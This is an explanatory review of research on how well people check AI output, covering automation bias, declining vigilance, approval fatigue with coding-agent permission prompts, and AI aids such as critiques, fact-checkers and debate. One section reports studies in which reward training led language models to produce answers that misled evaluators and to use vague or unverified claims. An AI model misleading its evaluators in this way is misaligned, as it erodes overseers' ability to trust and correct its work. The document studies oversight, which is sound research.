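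Knowing about AI protects reviewers from its mistakes less than knowing the subject does. Among the Greek teachers, those who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology were the least likely to correct a harsh AI mark. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients, and about 70 percent did. Physicians whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course may still have helped, but the trial couldn't test this because it included no physicians who hadn't taken it.

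People's attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance in *Bias in the Loop*. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also flagged more correct figures as wrong. But the experiment favoured sceptics, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Rejecting every figure would have scored 57 percent, compared with 43 percent for accepting them all. With an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, the same scepticism could easily have lowered accuracy.

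### Do explanations help people spot mistakes?

Romeo and Conti conclude that an AI's explanations often fail to improve people's decisions or reduce automation bias. In one study they reviewed, heatmaps showed radiologists which parts of a mammogram had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Other studies found that complicated explanations overloaded people, while very simple ones encouraged unwarranted trust.

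The review's 35 studies differ widely in their tasks and measures, and it does not combine their results into one estimate. Some found no automation bias. In one, participants followed an algorithm's advice selectively, when it matched their stereotypes about ethnic minorities.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a newer experiment, supports the conclusion about explanations. Participants who saw only an AI's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding written explanations made participants follow the AI more often, but much of the increase was in following wrong predictions, and their accuracy hardly changed. A fluent argument can make a wrong answer look as well supported as a right one. Romeo and Conti see more promise in making people do some checking of their own than in explanations.

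### How accurate does the AI have to be?

Advice reduces errors if it corrects more mistakes than it causes. The careful reviewer in the first section judged 86 of 100 cases correctly. Suppose this reviewer gets advice from an AI that is equally likely to be wrong on easy and hard cases, and accepts the AI's answer in half of the cases where they disagree.

If the AI were right about all 100 cases, it would disagree with the reviewer about the 14 that the reviewer got wrong, and correct 7 of them. If it were wrong about all 100, it would disagree about the other 86 and spoil 43. On average, a right piece of advice therefore prevents 0.07 errors and a wrong one causes 0.43. If p is the AI's accuracy, the two effects balance when:

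0.07 × p = 0.43 × (1 − p), so p = 0.86

The AI must be right 86 percent of the time, exactly as often as the reviewer. This holds for any reviewer who gives way equally often to right and wrong advice. A more discerning reviewer can benefit from a weaker AI, but the AI must be better if the errors it causes are more costly than those it prevents:

| Situation | Accuracy the AI needs |
|---|---|
| Reviewer gives way to half of right and half of wrong advice | 86% |
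| Reviewer gives way to half of right and a quarter of wrong advice | 75% |
| As in the first row, but each error caused costs three times as much as each error prevented | 95% |

In the face-matching experiment, right advice changed a wrong answer to a right one in 1,513 of 9,288 judgements (16.3 percent), and wrong advice did the reverse in 138 of 774 (17.8 percent). At those rates, advice would correct more answers than it spoiled if the system were right more than about 52 percent of the time. This threshold is low because participants were often wrong on their own, and because the system's mistakes fell on pairs that people also found difficult, so there were fewer right answers to spoil. The figure is a rough guide, since participants would presumably have trusted a system less if they knew it was right only half the time.

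The pathologists' AI seems to have been slightly too inaccurate to break even on decisions about the 25 percent line, since it spoiled 38 right decisions and corrected 29 wrong ones. Expert reviewers need better advice than beginners do because they have fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to lose.

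## Why do reviewers check less as AI errors become rarer?

In most experiments on AI advice, people use an unfamiliar system for a short time, and the researchers have it make errors fairly often. At work, a reviewer may check the same system for months and find it nearly always right. Under those conditions, someone who began by reading everything can become lenient or start rubber-stamping.

Reviewers do not always check less over time. Patent examiners who stayed at one grade for years became stricter. This may not carry over to AI review, because examiners find something to reject in most applications, while a person checking a good AI may go for days without finding an error.

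### Attention fades during a session

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in regular steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. They watched for two hours and reported each double jump they saw. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and over a quarter after that.

In most reviewing, the material stays in view longer than the signals in such experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those signals vanish, while a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A tired reviewer can still find the fault, but has to choose to keep looking.

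Anthropic tested this with Claude Code, its coding agent, which can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers in a practice environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

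Part of that decline may occur because people who approve requests without reading them reach 50 sooner, so they make up more of the testers who got that far. The testers also weren't risking their own code, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands they refused, so it is unclear whether they read the dangerous commands and missed the danger or never read them. The company published the study to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Still, testers caught so few dangerous commands even at the start that fatigue cannot be the main explanation.

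### Rare faults are easier to miss

Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Participants looked for tools among other objects on a screen. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when one display in a hundred did. In a later experiment, participants who could take back their last answer caught many of their own misses, which suggests they had got into the habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly.

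The effect also appears in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a breast screening service's ordinary work over nine months. The service's radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12 percent. The session also differed from daily work in that nobody would call a patient back for further tests based on the results. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards, and describes the effect as stubborn.

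One kind of error can be rare even when errors in general are not. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied a very large number of searches from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. An AI that makes mistakes in 5 percent of its reports might invent a source in only one in a thousand. A reviewer who regularly catches its arithmetic errors could still miss the invented source.

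Some of this is good sense. When faults are rare, most suspicions turn out to be wrong, so a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should demand stronger evidence before rejecting anything. In signal detection theory, the best threshold is:

c = ln[(1 − p) / (p × k)] / d′

Here p is the share of cases with a fault, d′ is the reviewer's ability, and k is how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. For the careful reviewer in the first section, whose ability is about 2.1, the formula gives these detection rates:

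| Share of cases with a fault | Best detection rate if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad | Best detection rate if a miss is 20 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 81% | 99% |
| 5% | 37% | 86% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 49% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. Letting most of the rare faults through is the right policy if a false alarm does as much harm as a miss, but not if a miss does far more harm, as with an undetected cancer or a deleted database. A reviewer who has drifted toward letting faults through may need clearer instructions about which mistakes matter.

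An AI that flags suspicious cases could help, but people tend to rely on it. *The message matters* tested an aid that displayed a message beside a mammogram instead of marking the image. Participants still made more mistakes when the aid was wrong. They missed fewer cancers when the aid gave definite warnings about suspicious images and no reassuring messages about the others.

### Trust grows when errors go unnoticed

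People also check less because they believe the AI is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people overseeing a better AI have more reason to stop making an effort. To test this, he had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 résumés each. Some recruiters worked without AI, and the others used one that was right about 99, 85 or 75 percent of the time. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, those with a weaker AI were less likely to automatically pick the candidate it recommended.

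These recruiters knew how good their AI was, so the experiment shows how people act on that knowledge. It doesn't show how they judge an AI's quality for themselves. The hospital radiologists who gradually rejected fewer of the blood clots an AI reported come closer to showing this, though they may have been learning correctly that the AI was reliable.

A run of correct outputs is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. An AI that is wrong 5 percent of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of getting 20 outputs in a row right. To be 95 percent confident that an AI's error rate is below 0.5 percent, a reviewer would have to check about 600 outputs thoroughly and find no errors.

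Few reviewers do that, so they see one output after another in which they notice nothing wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) calculates that if V is the number of outputs, p the error rate and d the detection rate, reviewers notice V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d). With 1,000 outputs and a 5 percent error rate, a reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors notices 40. If the same reviewer becomes careless and catches only 20 percent, they notice 10. The AI now seems four times as reliable, which looks like a reason to check even less. Leniency drift can therefore reinforce itself without any change in the AI, and reviewers can't detect it from their own experience.

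### Do reviewers lose the skill to check?

A reviewer who has relied on AI for long enough may no longer be able to do the work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to highlight adenomas. The clinics then switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

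Before they began using AI, 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations. In about the first three months afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4 percent in examinations they did without AI. The 95 percent confidence interval for this 6-point drop is wide, at 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. Most of the drop came from the five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The men's rate fell by 2.9 points, which could be due to chance.

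The clinics also became much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that this workload could explain the result. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. The waiting-list patients may also have differed from earlier ones, although the result held after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

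In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that the doctors were reallocating their skills, since someone who expects the AI to spot growths may put less effort into watching for them and more into getting a complete view of the bowel. They argued that this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails, such as by scheduling periods of work without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues said their study was a way to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

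A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when the AI goes away altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
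|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The trial might have missed a modest loss, because the inexperienced doctors had many months to improve with practice and some performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. But the experienced doctors performed over 1,000 examinations in each phase, and their rate barely changed.

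The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors still had the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary, which fits a lapse in habit better than a lost ability. An earlier experiment cited by both papers found that doctors' eyes moved less over the image when they had AI help. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* counts the Polish study among evidence too limited to show how large or lasting such effects are. Loss of skill is the least well-supported reason for worse checking, at least over months. No comparable study follows people who learn a job with AI and never practise it unaided.

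### When does checking pay?

Even an alert and skilled reviewer may decide that checking is not worth the effort. Checking an output pays if:

p × d × L > C

Suppose a check costs $10, catches 80 percent of errors, and prevents a loss of $500 each time it catches one. The average check saves $20 at a 5 percent error rate, but only $2 at 0.5 percent. Once the error rate drops below 2.5 percent, checking costs more than it saves.

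| Outputs | Error rate | Errors made | Checked? | Errors left | Cost of checks | Loss from errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | Yes | 10 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | No | 5 | $0 | $2,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | No | 50 | $0 | $25,000 |

If an organisation switches to the better AI and stops checking its work, half as many errors get through as with the worse AI and checks, and the organisation saves $10,000. If it then produces ten times as much, 50 errors get through, five times as many as before the switch. In Naito's milder example, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency and better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. Volume can also jump quickly. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and Naito notes that the trade press linked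 the surge to AI drafting.

Naito concludes that the total number of failures is the measure that matters where errors can cause severe harm. Whether this is right depends on what the extra outputs are worth. Ten thousand correct and prompt benefit payments may well justify 50 wrong ones. Ten thousand patents are harder to justify this way, since each one restricts what other people can make. If a single error could ruin the organisation, an average loss of $500 is the wrong figure to use. With a loss of $5,000 per error, checking would pay even at an error rate of 0.5 percent.

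The person who decides how carefully to check usually does the work of checking but doesn't bear the loss when an error gets through. An employer could offer a bonus for every correct output, but this becomes very expensive as the AI improves. In the example, when the AI's error rate is 5 percent, checking raises the share of correct outputs from 95 to 99 percent, so the bonus must be at least $250 per correct output to make those 4 points worth the reviewer's $10 of effort. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, checking adds only 0.4 points, so the bonus must be at least $2,500. Nearly all of that money goes to the reviewer for outputs the AI got right on its own.

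Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* (2026), they conclude that a rational manager might prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged, or might drop human review and accept occasional failures. The problem is smaller if the employer can reward effort directly, for instance by testing whether reviewers catch deliberately planted errors.

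Reviewers can also get the calculation wrong by misjudging the AI's error rate. A reviewer who believes it is 0.5 percent when it is 5 percent will skip checks that would have saved $20 each, and will let through 50 errors per thousand instead of 10. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how such misjudgements affect workers' effort, and therefore whether a more capable AI improves the joint performance of worker and AI.

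### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users, who check the AI's actions many times a day, approved 97 percent of its permission requests. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent and attributed users' loss of attention to "approval fatigue."

If both figures measure the same thing, refusals fell from 7 percent to 3 percent within months. Reviewers may have become more lenient, but the agent may also have improved, or the mix of users may have changed. Even careful reviewers would approve most commands if nearly all of them were safe. The result with planted commands is better evidence of careless approval, because reviewers should have refused those commands.

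When Claude Code presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39 percent of the time. They may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them and each one matters more. Plans also give people more to disagree with, since a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design.

Many users no longer approve every command. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had created a standing rule that allowed some commands to run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

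Experienced users are more likely to let an AI agent run without any manual approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for those with around 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They stopped it in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

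Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They still leave the agent alone in 91 percent of turns.

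Interruptions are also an imprecise measure of oversight. Anthropic found that 32 percent were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17 percent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent were because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users set longer tasks, they also have more time to interrupt during each turn. The comparison is also between different people, so those who reached 750 sessions may have been more attentive from the start.

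The figures show that people don't stop paying attention altogether as they grow used to an agent, but we can't tell from them whether experienced users catch more harmful actions than beginners. To find that out, Anthropic would have to compare how many known errors each group stopped.

### Delegation or failed oversight?

Checking only some actions can be sensible. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. In its sample of nearly a million actions by agents, only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A user who reviewed only these would read about eight actions in every thousand and could give each one proper attention. However, an AI model made these classifications, and a reversible action can still do harm if nobody notices it in time.

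Skipping routine checks is safer when people know where the AI tends to fail. Bastani and Cachon recommend systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that reviewers know where to look. Moehring, one of the researchers who advised dividing X-rays between radiologists and AI, would let the AI decide alone where its confidence is high, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, because no reviewer would see the errors it makes with high confidence.

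*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and describes three ways to supervise an agent: setting its task and permissions beforehand, watching it work, and reconstructing afterwards what it did. Permissions can only exclude dangers that someone thought of, and a later audit cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email. A user who stops approving each step removes that oversight unless they replace it, for example by limiting in advance what the agent can access.

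It is therefore reasonable to delegate with light checking if someone has measured the error rate through careful checks, the remaining errors do little harm or are easy to undo, and the people they would harm have a say in the decision. A developer who lets an agent edit a private project usually meets all three conditions, or at least bears the risk themselves.

In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied in bulk, after software had picked out the claims. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. If the figure is right, the doctors had no time to open a patient's file and were approving the software's decisions without checking them.

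The figure does not show how many of the denials were wrong. Plaintiffs suing other insurers cite the share of denials reversed on appeal, but those cases involve different systems, and patients who appeal probably have stronger claims than those who don't. The Cigna case is hard to defend as delegation because the patients bore the risk. A wrong denial costs the patient money and saves the insurer money, so the insurer has little financial reason to pay for a longer review. The patient would naturally assume that a doctor had considered the claim.

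## Can AI help people judge the output of another AI?

A reviewer who has too little time or knowledge to check an AI's answer could ask another AI for help. AI developers particularly want to know whether this works, because they use people's judgements to train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a separate model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer trains the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings.

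### When training rewards answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks to test whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder to notice. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

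Human ratings were too expensive to use throughout training, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For the reading task they tried two, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one based on the public's preferences between chatbots. In programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests. People then judged answers from the models before and after training:

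| Task and substitute for ratings | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column gives the share of faulty answers that evaluators missed. Training raised overall approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the models' accuracy. The evaluators made an effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on earlier ones. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluator wrote.

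Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The models that supplied the rewards never saw the passages. Under those conditions, a model can learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in the version with general preferences and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent.

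They did not repair the other two versions or repeat the study with people, and they still consider the general risk plausible. The original experiment remains good evidence that people approve more wrong answers from a model trained only to look right, but it is a poor guide to how often normal training produces such a model. The danger is probably greatest on tasks too hard for the AI, since a model that cannot solve a problem is in much the same position as one without access to the passage.

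*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent, but also increased unverified claims, vague wording and other misleading language in a test about selling products.

### Written critiques

The simplest form of help is a list of possible faults. OpenAI researchers tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). They asked people to write as many criticisms as they could of a short summary of a longer text, and showed some participants eight AI-written criticisms. Some summaries contained a flaw that a human writer had deliberately made hard to notice. People found 27 percent of these flaws without help and 45 percent with it.

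Participants had no time limit, and those with AI critiques took slightly longer than those without because they wrote more. They also made more unfounded criticisms, although the share that the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged valid was similar, at 73 percent without help and 71 percent with it. The average number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from participants being more willing to object.

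Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code so that the researchers would know what there was to find. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did. Those contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review, so lack of time does not explain the whole gap. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to their unfamiliarity with the particular software.

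CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. When contractors started from its comments and could edit or delete them, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. Contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms. Both models are now far out of date, and a current one would find more bugs. The division of labour may well be the same, with the AI searching for faults and the person deciding which are real.

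### Evidence without a verdict

A critique gives the reviewer a conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind researchers tested whether people do better when the AI shows them only what it found. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The title refers to the hope that people and AI make different mistakes, so that combining them can work better than either alone.

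The researchers built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it up to 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences, taking the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individual raters and 80.6 percent for the majority vote of several raters.

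Next, they accepted the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 62 percent and used the human majority vote for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the human majority 71.3 percent. The combination was 89.3 percent accurate overall, better than either the AI or the human majority alone.

In the main experiment, separate groups assessed these difficult sentences with different parts of the fact-checker's work, and one group saw none of it. Only showing people the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy. It raised individual accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 percent.

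The other kinds failed because their benefits and harms cancelled out. When the AI was right, raters who saw its quotations, reasoning and verdict reached 86 percent accuracy, compared with 71.3 percent for people working alone. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone. Showing the AI's stated confidence as well did not prevent this, even though that confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. Raters who saw only quotations gained less when the AI was right, reaching 79.3 percent. But when it was wrong, they did no worse than people working alone, scoring 64.0 percent against 61.5 percent, since a quotation can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

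When raters who had the quotations decided by majority vote, accuracy rose to 84.5 percent on the 280 sentences and 91.3 percent overall. The quotations probably don't explain the whole gain, because this round took place later and some raters had already done the task. In a further round, individuals working without help were right 82.7 percent of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1 percent at the start. By then the quotations made no significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

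The method also used a lot of human time. Raters took about four minutes per sentence, and the majority vote needed around five raters, so each difficult sentence took about 20 minutes of work.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

If people see only the cases where the AI is unsure, they can spend more time on each, but nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. Jain and colleagues report accuracy figures that work out to about 236 errors by their fact-checker. About 111 were in the 280 sentences sent to people, and the other 125 were in sentences the fact-checker was confident about. Even perfect raters could therefore have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5 percent.

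Their success also depended on the AI judging its own reliability well. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on a wider range of questions. More than 420 people answered questions from nine sources, covering general knowledge, long documents, expert science and the detection of deception. The AI, GPT-5-mini, answered 68.9 percent correctly, and the human majority 49.9 percent. The best rule for dividing the work between people and the AI reached 69.3 percent, a gain over the AI alone that was too small to distinguish from chance.

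One reason is that the AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9 percent of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached only about 78 percent accuracy. The other is that the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were. In the deception tests, where an overseer would most want a warning, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet in two of those three tests, people and the AI tended to make different mistakes, so dividing the questions between them might be worthwhile with a better signal than confidence.

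Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where its confidence was low. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's 37.7 percent. People improved by 17.4 points when the AI's answer was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. They tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. The participants were members of the public, and experts might have caught more of the AI's errors, especially in science.

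The two studies' results differ most on the doubtful cases. On those cases, Jain and colleagues' raters were about 11 points more accurate than the AI, while Xu and colleagues' raters were about 9 points less accurate. Handing a difficult case to a person helps only if the person is more likely than the AI to judge it correctly.

### Two AIs on opposite sides

Debate is a more ambitious way to help someone judge a question they could not answer alone. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person decides between them. Unlike a single adviser, each AI has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

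*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest tests with human judges, which recruited 507 people for five experiments. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition, participants questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the false statement half the time.

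The debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while accuracy with the single adviser went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence for debate than it seems, because the debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing. This was partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. If the debate had merely confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen by almost 9 points. With about 100 people in each group, the difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

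Combining several people's judgements worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve this result. Individual confidence was also informative. Judges who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, but only 28 percent of judges were that confident.

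In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, human judges reached 70.1 percent accuracy with debate, while AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 percent. Carro and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit for AI judges, which weakens the case for replacing the human judge. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

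Jain and colleagues tested a simpler version in which the fact-checker made one case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". Raters did no better than people working alone, but they also weren't misled when the AI was wrong. They may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help. Debate seems to protect people from a one-sided adviser, though a reviewer with five minutes per case may not have time to read both sides.

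### Does an assistant solve the time problem?

The best evidence that AI assistance saves time comes from a court, where the documents under review were legal filings, not AI output. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied requests to rule against people who had not responded to a debt claim. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 approved cases and found that 4 percent had defects serious enough that the court should have refused the request.

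They then gave 66 law students up to ten minutes per case. Half of the students had an AI assistant that said whether each requirement was met and highlighted the passages that supported its answer. These students spent 26 percent less time on each requirement, and their average accuracy was 5.3 points higher. They also caught more defects:

| What the defect should lead to | Cases with the defect (of 204) | Detection rate, alone → with AI | False alarms, alone → with AI |
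|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 11 | 73% → 82% | 18% → 9% |
| A smaller award | 18 | 61% → 94% | 7% → 9% |
| A correction by the creditor | 44 | 86% → 89% | 31% → 18% |

The numbers of defects are small, and the improvement in the first row amounts to a single case. The study's website also marked as met any requirement that a student had not reached after ten minutes. Some students without the assistant may therefore have missed defects because they ran out of time. That is realistic for a court, but it would mean that the AI's advantage was partly speed.

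The students saw the AI's verdicts, a kind of help that had misled the raters in Google DeepMind's experiment. They accepted some wrong recommendations that students working alone would have rejected, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes. It probably helped that they could check a highlighted date in seconds instead of searching 55 pages for the date of a debtor's last payment. The assistant was also more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements, so even fairly uncritical trust in it would have improved their accuracy.

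An assistant therefore saves the most time when its suggested faults are quick to confirm. Many are slow to confirm, such as an objection to the reasoning in a scientific argument or a claimed bug in unfamiliar software. If an assistant lists eight possible faults and each takes five minutes to check, the reviewer needs 40 minutes. If only two are real, the reviewer spends 20 minutes for each real fault found. A reviewer with only ten minutes can check two of the eight and has to accept the other six on trust or ignore them.

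### Faults that both AIs miss

An assistant that saves a reviewer time is of little use if it misses the same faults as the AI that wrote the answer. Suppose an answer-writing AI makes 100 errors, of which a hurried reviewer would catch 60 and an assistant would catch 70. If the reviewer and the assistant miss errors independently, only 12 get past both. If the assistant mostly catches obvious errors that the reviewer would have caught anyway, as many as 30 get past both.

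Using a copy of the model that wrote the answer is likely to produce such overlap, because the errors left in an answer tend to be ones the model did not detect while writing it. The overlap need not be complete, since recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. Saunders and colleagues used the same model as author and critic, and its critiques still helped people find flaws. However, their models could sometimes detect that an answer was poor without producing a criticism that explained why, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A reviewer who receives only written criticisms would not learn about those faults.

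Using different models as judges on a panel should help, and Carro and colleagues found some support for this. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent during discussion. Panels of seven judges drawn from several models did not have to agree, and their accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The researchers had instructed about half the judges to hold a false belief, so these results show how models influence each other more than how well they check ordinary work.

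An AI assistant can also pass its own errors to several people at once. In a study described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers scored one research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The study is too small to prove much, but the four reviewers may have anchored on the critique, in which case their agreement would not be four independent confirmations of the score.

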